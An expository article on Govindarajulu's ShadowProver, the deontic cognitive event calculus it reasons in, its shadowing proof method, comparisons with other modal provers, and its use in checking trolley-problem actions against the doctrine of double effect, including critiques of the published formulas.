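# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's ShadowProver and automated reasoning for cognitive calculi

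## What ShadowProver is for and how a problem is written for it

ShadowProver is an automated theorem prover, a program that takes a list of assumptions and a goal written in a formal language and searches for a proof of the goal. Most provers work in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of predicates ("x is a robot") and quantifiers ("every", "some"). ShadowProver works in logics that can also state what somebody knows, believes, intends or ought to do. It alternates between running an existing first-order prover and applying separate rules for these attitudes, a technique Govindarajulu calls shadowing.

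Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, the author of ShadowProver, earned his doctorate in computer science in 2013 at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, part of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. The RAIR Lab's *Current Members* lists him among the alumni, now a machine learning engineer at Meta. He developed the logic behind the prover with Selmer Bringsjord, the lab's director. Their papers cite a web page for the prover from 2016 and a public release from 2017. The software is open source and has Java and Common Lisp versions. The RAIR Lab credits the Lisp version to Govindarajulu and Anders Maraviglia.

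### The lab's programme

ShadowProver's purpose predates the prover. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how anyone could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. They proposed that a robot should act only when a proof shows the act to be permissible. The proof would use a deontic logic that formalises an ethical code chosen by people. They argued partly from trust, since software that behaves well on every test may still fail on the next case, whereas a proof that it will behave as expected rules out such a failure. The proof covers only the formulae, however, so someone must still ensure that they represent the hospital correctly.

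By 2021 the programme had four steps, which Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, set out as follows:

1. Choose an ethical theory, or several, and formalise it.
2. Automate the search for proofs about what the theory permits and forbids.
3. Build that reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. Put the operating system into a physical robot.

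ShadowProver belongs to step 2. The lab takes no side on which ethical theory to use in step 1, and its members have worked with utilitarian, duty-based, virtue-based and divine-command theories. The reason for step 3 comes from an earlier chapter by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. They argued that ethical control anywhere else would be "at best dangerously brittle", because they worried that other software could tamper with safeguards that sit above the operating system. In their 2021 case study, Bringsjord and colleagues counted only the choice of theory as complete; they had put part of the reasoning into ShadowProver and had not finished the operating system or the robot. Even so, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which Govindarajulu and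 Bringsjord co-wrote, attributes to them the view that machines are already artificial moral agents.

### The language

ShadowProver is mainly used with the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). DCEC is a cognitive calculus, a formal language with inference rules for attitudes such as knowledge, belief and intention. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives "Galileo believes that the earth moves" as an example of a sentence that reports one. Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced cognitive calculi in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether a child understands that another person can be wrong about something.

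Every object in DCEC has a type, which rules out nonsensical statements, such as one in which a moment of time performs an action. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) lists agents, moments of time, events, action types, actions and fluents. An action type is abstract, such as eating. When a particular agent carries it out, the result is an action, which is a kind of event. A fluent is a fact that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "the lamp is lit".

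The underlying first-order theory is the event calculus, a set of axioms for how events change what holds over time. *happens(e, t)* means that event *e* happens at time *t*, and *Holds(f, t)* means that fluent *f* holds at *t*. Events *initiate* some fluents and *terminate* others. If John switches on a lamp at time 3, initiating the fluent *lit(lamp)*, then *Holds(lit(lamp), 7)* follows unless something puts the lamp out in between.

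So far the language describes only the physical world. DCEC expresses beliefs and other attitudes with modal operators, which are symbols that apply to a whole statement and need their own rules. The RAIR Lab explains that beliefs can't be added as another kind of fluent, because first-order logic allows two names for the same thing to be swapped wherever they occur. If Ann believes that the caller is a stranger, and the caller is her brother, it would follow that Ann believes her brother is a stranger.

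| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes at time t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | Agent a says to agent b at time t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge at time t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | Agent a desires at time t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends at time t that φ |
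| O(a, t, φ, χ) | If φ holds, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ |

The letter φ can stand for a formula that itself contains operators, so attitudes nest to any depth. Unlike the other operators, obligation takes a condition. If φ is "the patient is in pain" and χ is "the nurse gives the patient medication", then O(*nurse*, *noon*, φ, χ) means "If the patient is in pain, the nurse ought at noon to see to it that she gives the patient medication." Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose this form because the unconditional "ought" of standard deontic logic leads to well-known contradictions. Their grammar allows χ to be only the happening or non-happening of an action, so a prohibition is an obligation that the action not happen. Their trolley simulation does not strictly follow this rule, since it contains an obligation that two people not die.

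For an everyday sentence, take "John believes now that Mary believed that it was raining", which Bringsjord and colleagues formalise in a smaller sibling of DCEC. In DCEC's vocabulary it comes out as:

∃t [ *prior*(t, *now*) ∧ B(*john*, *now*, B(*mary*, t, *Holds*(*raining*, t))) ]

Read from the outside in, the formula means that there is a moment t before now such that John believes now that Mary believed at t that it was raining at t. Because "there is a moment" stands outside John's belief, his belief is about a particular moment. If it stood inside, John would believe only that Mary had thought so at some time or other. The English could mean either, so whoever writes the formula has to decide.

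User input to ShadowProver looks plainer. In the Python interface, an assumption can be as short as `(Believes! john happy)`. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) includes a demonstration with this assumption, a matching one for `smiling`, and the goal `(Believes! john (and happy smiling))`. The Java version reads whole problem files. According to the installation notes in the RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* repository, the program needs Java 8 and has been known not to work on newer versions.

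Deciding what goes into the file is harder. Bringsjord and colleagues raise the objection that what their AI knows and believes appears "as if by magic", because people have written it in by hand. They plan to draw on existing databases of knowledge, and suggest that automated reasoning might later generate new beliefs from what an agent perceives. As of 2021, an error in the hand-written assumptions carried through to the proof.

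### Four rules of inference

DCEC's proof rules follow natural deduction, a step-by-step style of proof. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) notes that mathematicians commonly use this style and teachers use it in logic courses. To the usual rules for "and", "if", "every" and so on, DCEC adds inference schemata for the operators. A schema is a rule pattern that lets one draw a conclusion of a certain form from premises of a certain form. Four of these schemata are especially important. In them, Γ stands for a set of formulae, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ.

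The **closure of belief** rule lets one infer B(a, t₂, φ) from B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂. An agent that believes some statements therefore believes, from then on, everything provable from them.

**Perception to knowledge.** C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)). It is common knowledge that whoever perceives something knows it.

**Knowledge to truth.** From K(a, t, φ), infer φ. Nobody knows a falsehood. Belief has no such rule.

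Under the **obligation-to-intention** rule, K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) follows from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ). If an agent believes that the condition φ holds, believes that it ought to see to χ if φ holds, and really is under that obligation, then it knows that it intends χ.

To see how the rules work together, suppose a robot perceives that a door is open. By the perception rule, it is common knowledge that if the robot perceives that the door is open, it knows that the door is open. A further rule lets us infer that any given agent knows this conditional, and the knowledge-to-truth rule then lets us infer the conditional itself. One ordinary step shows that the robot knows the door is open, and applying knowledge to truth again shows that the door is open. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which uses DCEC to describe a room, shortens such chains with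 derived rules that lead directly from perception to knowledge and from knowledge to belief.

So whatever an agent perceives is true. A false report from a faulty camera is not a perception in DCEC's sense, and entering it under P puts a contradiction into the problem.

The obligation rule links ethics to action. It requires the nurse only to believe that the patient is in pain, but her obligation must be real. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) still include all three premises in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*. In the 2019 paper's reduced calculus, Govindarajulu and colleagues dropped the requirement that the obligation be real, and the rule concludes that the agent has χ as a goal. Both versions idealise agents, since neither allows an agent to recognise a genuine duty without forming the aim of meeting it.

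The closure rule is an even stronger idealisation, since an agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has ever proved. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that normal humans are not like this, and defend the rule as a closer model of organisations and of "more strategic actors". Some dialects limit how deeply operators may nest. The condition t₁ ≤ t₂ adds a less obvious idealisation, that beliefs never lapse. If an agent believes on Monday that a building is empty that day, and on Tuesday comes to believe that it was not empty on Monday, the rule leaves it with both beliefs on Tuesday. Since anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the agent then holds every other belief as well. IDCEC, a later extension in which beliefs carry degrees of likelihood, handles conflicting beliefs.

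### What a logic for ethics needs

Govindarajulu and colleagues justify the logic's complexity with requirements drawn from the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible. The logic needs several operators at once because the principle involves belief, intention and obligation together. The operators need time indices because the principle concerns what the agent intended when it acted. The logic also needs quantifiers to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

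Finally, the logic must be able to represent an agent's beliefs about itself *as* itself, which philosophers call *de se* beliefs. A robot that does not know it is unit 7 can believe that unit 7 is about to lose power without believing that it is about to lose power itself. *De se* beliefs are needed for a version of the doctrine that allows self-sacrifice, in which an agent may use harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls on itself alone.

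The same authors set three requirements for any reasoner for such a logic. It should have simple arithmetic and causation built in, so that it can work out consequences efficiently. It should present its reasoning in a form that people can verify and understand. It should also find answers as well as check them, which here means identifying the most ethical action available. They left uncertainty and counterfactuals ("what would have happened if") off the core list, though they grant that some theories need them.

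The cut-down calculus in the 2019 paper meets the requirements for several operators, time and quantifiers, but not the one for beliefs about oneself. Explanation is also a problem, because the calculus's first-order steps use resolution, the technique inside many automated provers. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues insisted on natural deduction because resolution produces proofs that are "generally impenetrable to human beings".

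### Proof rules or possible worlds

DCEC gives operators such as B, for belief, their meaning entirely through the rules for using them in proofs, an approach known as proof-theoretic semantics. Most logicians who work on knowledge and belief instead use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. On the usual account, "Ann believes that it is raining" is true if it is raining in every world compatible with what Ann believes. A logic normally comes with a language, a set of inference rules and a semantics, which is an account of when its sentences are true. The recipe in the RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* is to add operators for the attitudes and then "Delete S", where S is the semantics.

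The lab's members have several reasons for avoiding possible worlds. One is that the language is easier to extend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard any new operator as legitimate if it has suitable inference schemata, so nobody has to define its meaning across worlds. They also want to stay faithful to human reasoning, which they think proceeds by argument and not by surveying worlds. Bringsjord and colleagues add that possible worlds give the wrong account of knowledge. In their view, an agent knows something when it believes it on the basis of a proof or argument, and possible worlds leave out that justification. The objection has force, but DCEC makes little use of it, since its published rules contain no step from justified true belief to knowledge.

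A defender of possible worlds can reply that rules alone can go badly wrong. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk", whose two rules look harmless singly but together allow anything to be proved from anything. A semantics guards against this by letting us check that each rule leads only from truths to truths. Bringsjord and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to describe a cognitive calculus as sound or complete in that sense, because it has no separate notion of truth to measure it against, although they also mention a substitute semantics built on graphs of arguments. Yet in 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello had themselves written that any logic requires a semantic component. In 2019, Govindarajulu and his co-authors planned to prove only that their algorithm is sound and complete relative to a core set of rules. Such a proof would show that the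 program follows the rules, but not that the rules are good.

Possible worlds also don't limit a logician to a few attitudes. Vanderveken's *Formal Semantics for Propositional Attitudes* proposes a model-based semantics for attitudes of every kind, intended to repair the standard logic of belief that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka. The best-known objection to that logic is that its agents believe all the consequences of their beliefs, and DCEC's closure rule has the same result.

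The dispute also has a practical side, since translating modal problems into classical higher-order logic lets general-purpose provers handle many modal logics without new software. Gleißner, Steen and Benzmüller (2017) took this approach in *Theorem Provers For Every Normal Modal Logic*. *Normal* modal logics are those that fit the possible-worlds pattern. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) treats any disagreement between provers on the same problem as a sign of an error in the translation or in a prover. DCEC problems could be cross-checked in a similar way, since the RAIR Lab lists a second DCEC prover, TALOS, built on different first-order software.

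## Finding a proof by shadowing

Programmers have spent decades making first-order provers fast, and Govindarajulu designed ShadowProver to benefit from that work. But first-order logic has no operators for knowledge or belief. Earlier provers worked around this in two ways, both of which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rejected.

### Two simpler reductions

The quickest way is to treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate, like "is taller than". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show what goes wrong with a murder case, in which a prover could reason about an agent *a* as follows:

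1. Agent *a* knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife (given).
2. Agent *a* does not know that Moe is the killer (given).
3. Moe owns the knife (given).
4. Since Moe and the knife's owner are the same person, the prover swaps one for the other in line 1 and concludes that *a* knows that Moe is the killer.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2.

The three given lines can all be true together, so the error is in line 4, which makes the same invalid swap as in the case of Ann and her brother. According to the RAIR Lab's *The deontic cognitive event calculus DCEC*, more complex ways of encoding belief in first-order logic all seem to fail too. That claim is too strong if it covers every encoding, because translations that use possible worlds avoid the contradiction.

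The other way is to write the whole proof system inside first-order logic. Formulae become objects that the prover reasons about, and each inference rule becomes an axiom about which of these objects are provable. Line 4 no longer follows, because the axioms determine what the prover may swap and where. But the prover must apply those axioms even to get from "p and q" to "p", a step it could otherwise take directly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this approach accurate but "excruciatingly slow", though they give no timings.

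### Hiding the modal formulae

Shadowing keeps the fast prover and hides from it the formulae that it would misuse. Govindarajulu and colleagues define it in three stages. *Atomizing* a formula φ means assigning it a symbol of its own, written A[φ], which has no internal structure. Each formula also has a *level*:

| Level | What the formula contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only propositional symbols | *Rainy* |
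| 1 | Predicates or quantifiers | *Sleepy(jack)* |
| 2 | Modal operators | K(a, t, *Sleepy(jack)*) |

*Shadowing* a formula to a given level means replacing every part of it above that level with the part's own symbol, all at once. The algorithm shadows to level 1, which hides the modal operators and leaves ordinary predicates and quantifiers visible. It then works as a loop:

1. Shadow the premises and the goal to level 1.
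2. Give the result to the first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop and return the proof.
3. If it fails, go back to the unshadowed premises, apply every modal inference schema that fits, and add the conclusions.
4. Reason forward inside each modal context. For example, take everything that *a* believes, work out what follows, and add the results as further beliefs of *a*. The algorithm calls itself to do this, so it can handle beliefs about beliefs.
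5. If steps 3 and 4 produced nothing new, report failure. Otherwise return to step 1 with the larger set of premises.

If the prover finds a proof that treats *p* as a bare symbol, replacing *p* with K(a, Killer(Moe)), the formula for "*a* knows that Moe is the killer" without its time, still gives a proof, because no step depended on what *p* stood for. Giunchiglia and Sebastiani used a similar idea for propositional modal logic in the 1990s. Their solvers replaced modal formulae with symbols, ran a propositional solver on the result, and then checked the replaced formulae separately.

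### Two runs by hand

In the Python demonstration, John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes both at once. On the first round, the prover receives two premises, *p* and *q*, and a goal, *r*. Nothing connects the three symbols, so the prover fails. Step 4 then derives "happy and smiling" from the contents of John's two beliefs, and the loop adds B(john, happy ∧ smiling) to the premises. This formula's symbol is *r*, so on the second round the goal is already among the premises.

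DCEC also has a schema that directly joins two beliefs into one. The reduced calculus in the 2019 paper lacks this schema, and its three rules as printed are too weak for the paper's own demonstration. Its rule for combining beliefs cancels a statement in one belief against its negation in another, and *happy* and *smiling* contain no such pair.

In the murder case, let *p* stand for "*a* knows that the knife's owner is the killer" and *q* for "*a* knows that Moe is the killer". The prover receives *p*, ¬*q* and Moe = owner(knife). It can swap "Moe" and "owner(knife)" wherever either appears, but neither appears inside *p* or *q*, so it can't derive line 4 and no contradiction arises. If the loop continues, step 3 applies the knowledge-to-truth rule, which adds Killer(owner(knife)) to the premises. The prover can then substitute "Moe" for "owner(knife)" and derive that Moe is the killer,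 but it still can't derive that *a* knows this.

Suppose that *a* then finds out who owns the knife. We replace line 2, which would become false, with K(a, Moe = owner(knife)). The goal is now K(a, Killer(Moe)). The first call fails as before, because the new premise is just another symbol. Step 4 gathers what *a* knows, namely that the knife's owner is the killer and that Moe is the knife's owner. Killer(Moe) follows from these by ordinary first-order reasoning, so the loop adds K(a, Killer(Moe)) and the second call succeeds.

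### Negations and variables

Read literally, the 2019 definition replaces too much of a formula with a single new symbol. The formula ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) contains a modal operator, so it is itself at level 2, and the definition replaces all of it, including the negation sign. The prover would then have unrelated symbols for "*a* knows that Moe is the killer" and "*a* does not know that Moe is the killer", and could not detect that the two statements contradict each other. The conditional "If *a* knows that Moe is the killer, *a* calls the police" would also become a single symbol, so the prover could not use it to derive that *a* calls the police, even given that *a* knows Moe is the killer.

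Other descriptions of the program avoid this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in 2017 that the prover converts only "modal atoms", formulae that begin with an operator. The RAIR Lab likewise says it replaces atomic modal formulae wherever they occur, even when nested. The negation sign then stays visible, as in the run above. The authors almost certainly intended this.

Variables also cause trouble on this reading. Suppose P(x) means that x is a suspect. In "for every x, *a* believes P(x)", shadowing replaces "*a* believes P(x)" with a symbol *s* that doesn't contain x, so the whole formula just means *s*. "*a* believes P(Moe)" gets a different symbol. The prover therefore can't infer "*a* believes that Moe is a suspect" from "*a* believes of everyone that they are a suspect". Nor can it apply a rule such as "for every x, if *a* believes that x is a suspect, *a* follows x" to Moe. A schema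 in the full DCEC may offer a remedy, since it makes it common knowledge that what holds of everything holds of any particular thing. With that schema, the loop could add the missing step for Moe, if it picks Moe from all the names it might try.

Hiding a variable can also allow an invalid inference. "For some x, *a* believes P(x)" becomes "for some x, *s*", which again means plain *s*. So from "there is someone whom *a* believes to be a suspect" the prover could conclude that *a* believes this of everyone. The error depends on both formulae using the letter x, since "*a* believes P(y)" would get a different symbol. A program could prevent it by renaming variables before hiding anything. It could instead keep x as an argument of the symbol, but equality could then act on the argument, again allowing the kind of substitution that caused the problem with Moe. These results come from analysing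 the published definition, not from reported bugs, and the released code may handle variables differently.

### Soundness, completeness and time limits

A prover is sound if it proves only what follows by the rules, and complete if it can find a proof whenever one exists. Govindarajulu and colleagues presented their algorithm as a sketch and left both properties to future work. They also reported no benchmarks, explaining that DCEC had no similar reasoning systems to compare with (they did not mention TALOS). They planned to isolate fragments of the calculus that other modal provers could also handle.

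In a talk from the same year, *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) gave a partial result for a small language with only propositional formulae and belief. They represented an agent's view of the world by a structure containing a set of propositional formulae and a further structure for each agent. A propositional formula holds in a structure if the set proves it, and "*a* believes φ" holds if φ holds in the structure for *a*. Resolution is the rule that derives "rain or ice" from "rain or snow" and "no snow, or ice". They argued that it preserves what holds, both on its own and inside a belief.

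The argument has a gap because it assumes that whenever an "or" statement is provable, one of its parts is too. A set that contains only "it is raining or snowing" proves that statement without proving either part. The rule is still safe for purely propositional statements, because anything that resolution derives from provable statements is itself provable. Even a repaired argument would cover only two rules, not the loop that applies them, and would leave out quantifiers. The authors listed soundness and completeness theorems for more operators as future work.

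In 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues said soundness and completeness were beyond the scope of their paper and referred readers to the 2019 paper, which proves neither. No later proof or benchmark seems to have appeared.

Some limits would remain even with such proofs. First-order logic is undecidable, so although a program can find a proof whenever one exists, no program can recognise every case in which none exists. The 2019 sketch assumes a first-order prover that reports failure in every such case. A real prover may search for ever, and the loop would then never reach the modal rules, so a working version has to limit each call. Step 4 has no natural end either, because someone who believes *p* also believes "p and p", "p or q" and so on without limit, and the sketch does not specify which conclusions to draw.

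Bringsjord and colleagues rely on time limits. They compare their approach to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting a solution that is good enough, and report that none of their three case studies came close to the limits. That is encouraging for those problems but gives little idea of how search time grows with the number of premises. A timeout also doesn't show whether the goal is unprovable or just needs a longer search. The difference matters for any ethical test that requires something *not* to be provable, as parts of the double effect test do.

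The same authors accept harder problems in exchange for a more expressive language. In one of their examples, a trainer called David knows that certain properties make any dog that has them scary, and that prominent muscles and long incisors are among these properties. He perceives that a dog called Rover has both, and ShadowProver proves that Rover is scary. The premises describe properties of properties, which first-order logic can't express directly, and the 2019 sketch doesn't cover such statements. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that queries at this level are often not even semi-decidable, meaning that no search is guaranteed to find the answer even when the answer is yes. But the theorem they cite concerns truth in all models, and DCEC has no models. If a program can check every step of a DCEC proof, as they require, it could in principle list all possible proofs and eventually reach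 any that exists.

They also question the usual view that a more expressive logic is harder to automate. Gödel's speed-up theorem shows that some proofs become vastly shorter in a higher-order logic, but a short proof can still be hard to find.

### Other modal provers

Translation through possible worlds handles the murder case differently. In some of the worlds compatible with what *a* knows, the knife belongs to somebody else, so *a* cannot work out who the killer is from the fact that Moe actually owns it. Variables stay visible throughout the translation. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) includes automatic proofs that, if every world contains the same objects, "for every x, necessarily P(x)" and "necessarily, for every x, P(x)" imply each other. According to *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), translation into higher-order logic is complete for first-order modal logics, and difficulties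 begin only when the modal logic has higher-order quantifiers.

ShadowProver has no comparable guarantee, but its users can add inference schemata of their own in a special-purpose language.

*Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller, 2022) provides the best recent evidence on speed and reliability. The study took 600 problems from a standard library, set most of them in 15 versions of modal logic, and ran the resulting 8,720 problems with a limit of 60 seconds each. ShadowProver was not tested. Two provers, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M, worked directly in modal logic, while the rest used translations into first-order or higher-order logic. MleanCoP proved more theorems than any other single system in eight of the twelve settings it could handle. Taken together, though, the higher-order systems proved 1.1% more theorems than the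 two direct provers and disproved 45.0% more conjectures. *Discernment is all you need* (2026) claims that such translations can often outperform direct provers. These figures strongly support that claim for disproving conjectures, but only weakly for proving theorems.

A system disproves a conjecture by building a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* gives a simple example, in which the program Nitpick refutes "whatever is true is necessarily true" with a two-world model. A countermodel can show the user which assumption is missing, whereas ShadowProver's loop can only report that it found no proof.

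The comparison also turned up a probable bug in nanoCoP-M. It and MleanCoP gave opposite answers on 11 problems, and after checking by hand and against the translations, Steen and colleagues suspected that nanoCoP-M was unsound. Running ShadowProver on the same library could expose similar errors, but the problems would need adapting because they have no times and mostly only one operator. DCEC's knowledge operator, restricted to one agent and one moment, obeys much the same rules as a standard modal logic called M, so the M problems would be a natural place to start. The library also treats names as rigid, meaning that they refer to the same thing in every world. If "the knife's owner" were rigid, *a* really would know that Moe was the killer, so the library's conventions rule out the cases that shadowing was meant to handle. Of the direct provers that Steen and colleagues list, only GQML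 supports non-rigid terms.

### The software

The first-order prover inside ShadowProver is SNARK, short for SRI's New Automated Reasoning Kit. *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000) describes it as a tool for artificial intelligence and software engineering that handles large sets of assertions and lets users add special-purpose reasoning procedures. NASA used it in Amphion, a system that assembles software from existing components. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose SNARK because it is easy to extend and comes with theories of simple arithmetic and lists. They planned to try other first-order provers later. They built ShadowProver into HyperSlate, the lab's program for constructing proofs on screen.

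The code now exists in several copies. The RAIR Lab archived an older one on 11 October 2023, making it read-only. That copy is about half Common Lisp and a quarter Java, with most of the rest in Clojure and HTML. The lab keeps it because *ShadowAdjudicator*, the lab's program for weighing conflicting arguments, uses it for deductive reasoning through a Python interface. That interface runs in Docker, which packages a program with the older software it needs. A separate lab repository holds the Java version, with a folder of tutorial problems and a script that runs the prover on a problem file. The Java version's Python interface is on Govindarajulu's own branch.

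James Oswald, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has written *Eminence Prover*, another prover for DCEC and IDCEC. It can call several other provers, so it could be used to test how much ShadowProver's results depend on SNARK.

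## Checking an action against the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the main ethical principle that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have automated with ShadowProver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. On this view, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

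Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because many legal systems use it and partly because experiments suggest that ordinary people's judgements follow it, whatever their ethical views. But they also cite an experiment by Malle and colleagues, which found that people judge a robot's choice in such a dilemma differently from a human's, so a robot that copies human judgement may still not do what people want it to do. Two other groups had already implemented versions of the doctrine in logic programming, but in languages without modal operators for belief and intention.

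### The clauses and the formal conditions

The informal version has five clauses. An agent may perform an action if:

- **C1.** The action is not forbidden.
- **C2.** Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount γ.
- **C3.** The agent intends only the good effects (C3a) and none of the bad ones (C3b).
- **C4.** The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- **C5.** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

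The formal version adds a utility function μ, which gives each fluent a number at each moment. Good effects have positive utility and bad effects negative utility. Γ contains everything the system assumes about the world and the agent, σ describes the situation, and H is the last moment that the check takes into account. Γ ⊬ φ means that φ is not provable from Γ, and the symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". For an agent *a* considering an action α at time *t*, the conditions are:

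| Condition | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬*happens*(*action*(a, α), t)) | α is not forbidden |
| F2 | The utilities of the fluents that α initiates, minus those of the fluents it terminates, summed over every moment from t+1 to H, exceed γ | The good outweighs the bad by enough |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, *Holds*(g, y)) for some good effect g and later moment y | The agent intends a good effect |
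| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, *Holds*(b, y)) for every bad effect b and later moment y | The agent intends no bad effect |
| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(*Holds*(b, t₁), *Holds*(g, t₂)) for every bad b and good g | No harm is a means to a good effect |

Variants of F3 and F4 cover effects in which something ends or does not hold, such as relief from pain. An event-calculus simulation computes the consequences needed for F2, and ShadowProver checks F1, F3a and F3b. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report F4 separately. They left out F5, the counterpart of C5, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

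The formula for F1 does not match its intended meaning. An obligation that α *not* happen is a prohibition, so ¬O(…) means that α is not forbidden. In the preprint, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's F1 requires ¬O(…) to be unprovable. A robot with consistent rules would then pass F1 for an action that its rules forbid, and fail it for an action that it could prove to be allowed. The formula probably contains a stray negation. The published version later lists ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) under the label "Prohibitions", so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord seem to have taken the negated formula for a prohibition in both places. Without the extra negation, F1 requires that no prohibition on α be provable, which fits the label "not forbidden" much better.

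### Two trolley problems

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the conditions on two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5, who cannot get out of the way. In the first dilemma, the agent can switch the trolley from position 3 to the start of track 2, but it will then kill a third person, P3, at position 3 on that track. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3. The collision will kill P3 and stop the trolley. The doctrine is usually taken to allow switching and forbid pushing.

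| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F3a, F3b | Hold | Hold |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for the two dilemmas together, which brings the total for everything to about 4.2 seconds.

F1 holds because nothing in Γ forbids either action. F3a holds because the authors gave the agent an obligation to save P1 and P2, which the obligation-to-intention rule turns into an intention. They would have preferred the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the people. F3b holds because nothing in Γ implies that the agent intends P3's death.

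Taken literally, F2 rejects both actions. The utility function gives −1 for a person being dead and 0 for everything else, and neither action ends anybody's death, so the sum can't rise above zero, while γ is 0.5. F2 makes sense only if the gain is the difference between acting and doing nothing. Each simulation was run with and without the action, so this comparison was presumably made, although the formula does not include it. One death instead of two is then a gain of 1, and both actions pass. F3a has a similar gap, because P1 and P2 staying alive neither starts nor ends a fluent.

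Because F2 adds up utilities at every moment, the gain also depends on the horizon H. The trolley moves one position per moment, so without intervention it reaches P1 at time 4 and P2 at time 5. It reaches P3 at time 6 after switching and at time 3 after pushing. If H is 10 and each person counts as dead from the moment the trolley arrives, doing nothing scores −13, switching −5 and pushing −8. A longer horizon increases both gains while the threshold stays at 0.5, so the threshold does not correspond to any fixed number of lives. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine. That is right for F3b and F4, which then cover more effects, but a longer horizon makes F2 easier to satisfy for both switching and pushing.

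### Testing whether a harm is a means

Only F4 separates the two actions. To decide whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the check removes the objects involved in the harm and tests whether the good effect still follows. The only object involved in P3's death is P3. In the switching case, deleting every formula that mentions P3 leaves the trolley, the tracks and the switch as they were, and P1 and P2 still survive, so P3's death is a side effect. In the pushing case, the deletion also removes the formula that describes the push, because it mentions P3. The trolley then runs on and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means to saving them.

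As printed, the definition does the reverse. The expression ⊗(Γ, θ) denotes the formulae in Γ that contain none of the terms in θ. The definition of "means" then subtracts this set from Γ, which leaves only the formulae that *do* mention P3. The published version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appears to keep the subtraction. Their explanation in words is clear enough, and using ⊗(Γ, θ) on its own would match it.

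The test has a deeper problem, which the authors illustrate with a bat and a window. It correctly counts hitting the window with the bat as a means to breaking it, since nothing breaks without the bat and the window. But the window is involved in both events, and removing it would prevent the breakage whatever the cause, so the test reaches the correct answer without establishing that the hit broke the window.

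The same flaw gives a wrong answer in other examples. Suppose a painkiller makes a patient drowsy at noon and relieves her pain by one o'clock. The drowsiness is a side effect, but removing the patient removes the relief, so the test classes the drowsiness as a means and F4 rejects the treatment. Medicine is one of the main areas where people apply the doctrine, and in medicine the good and bad effects usually fall on the same person. The test also goes wrong when the person harmed is the one who helps. If a firefighter burns her hand while carrying a child out of a house, removing the firefighter leaves the child inside, so the test classes the burn as a means to the rescue.

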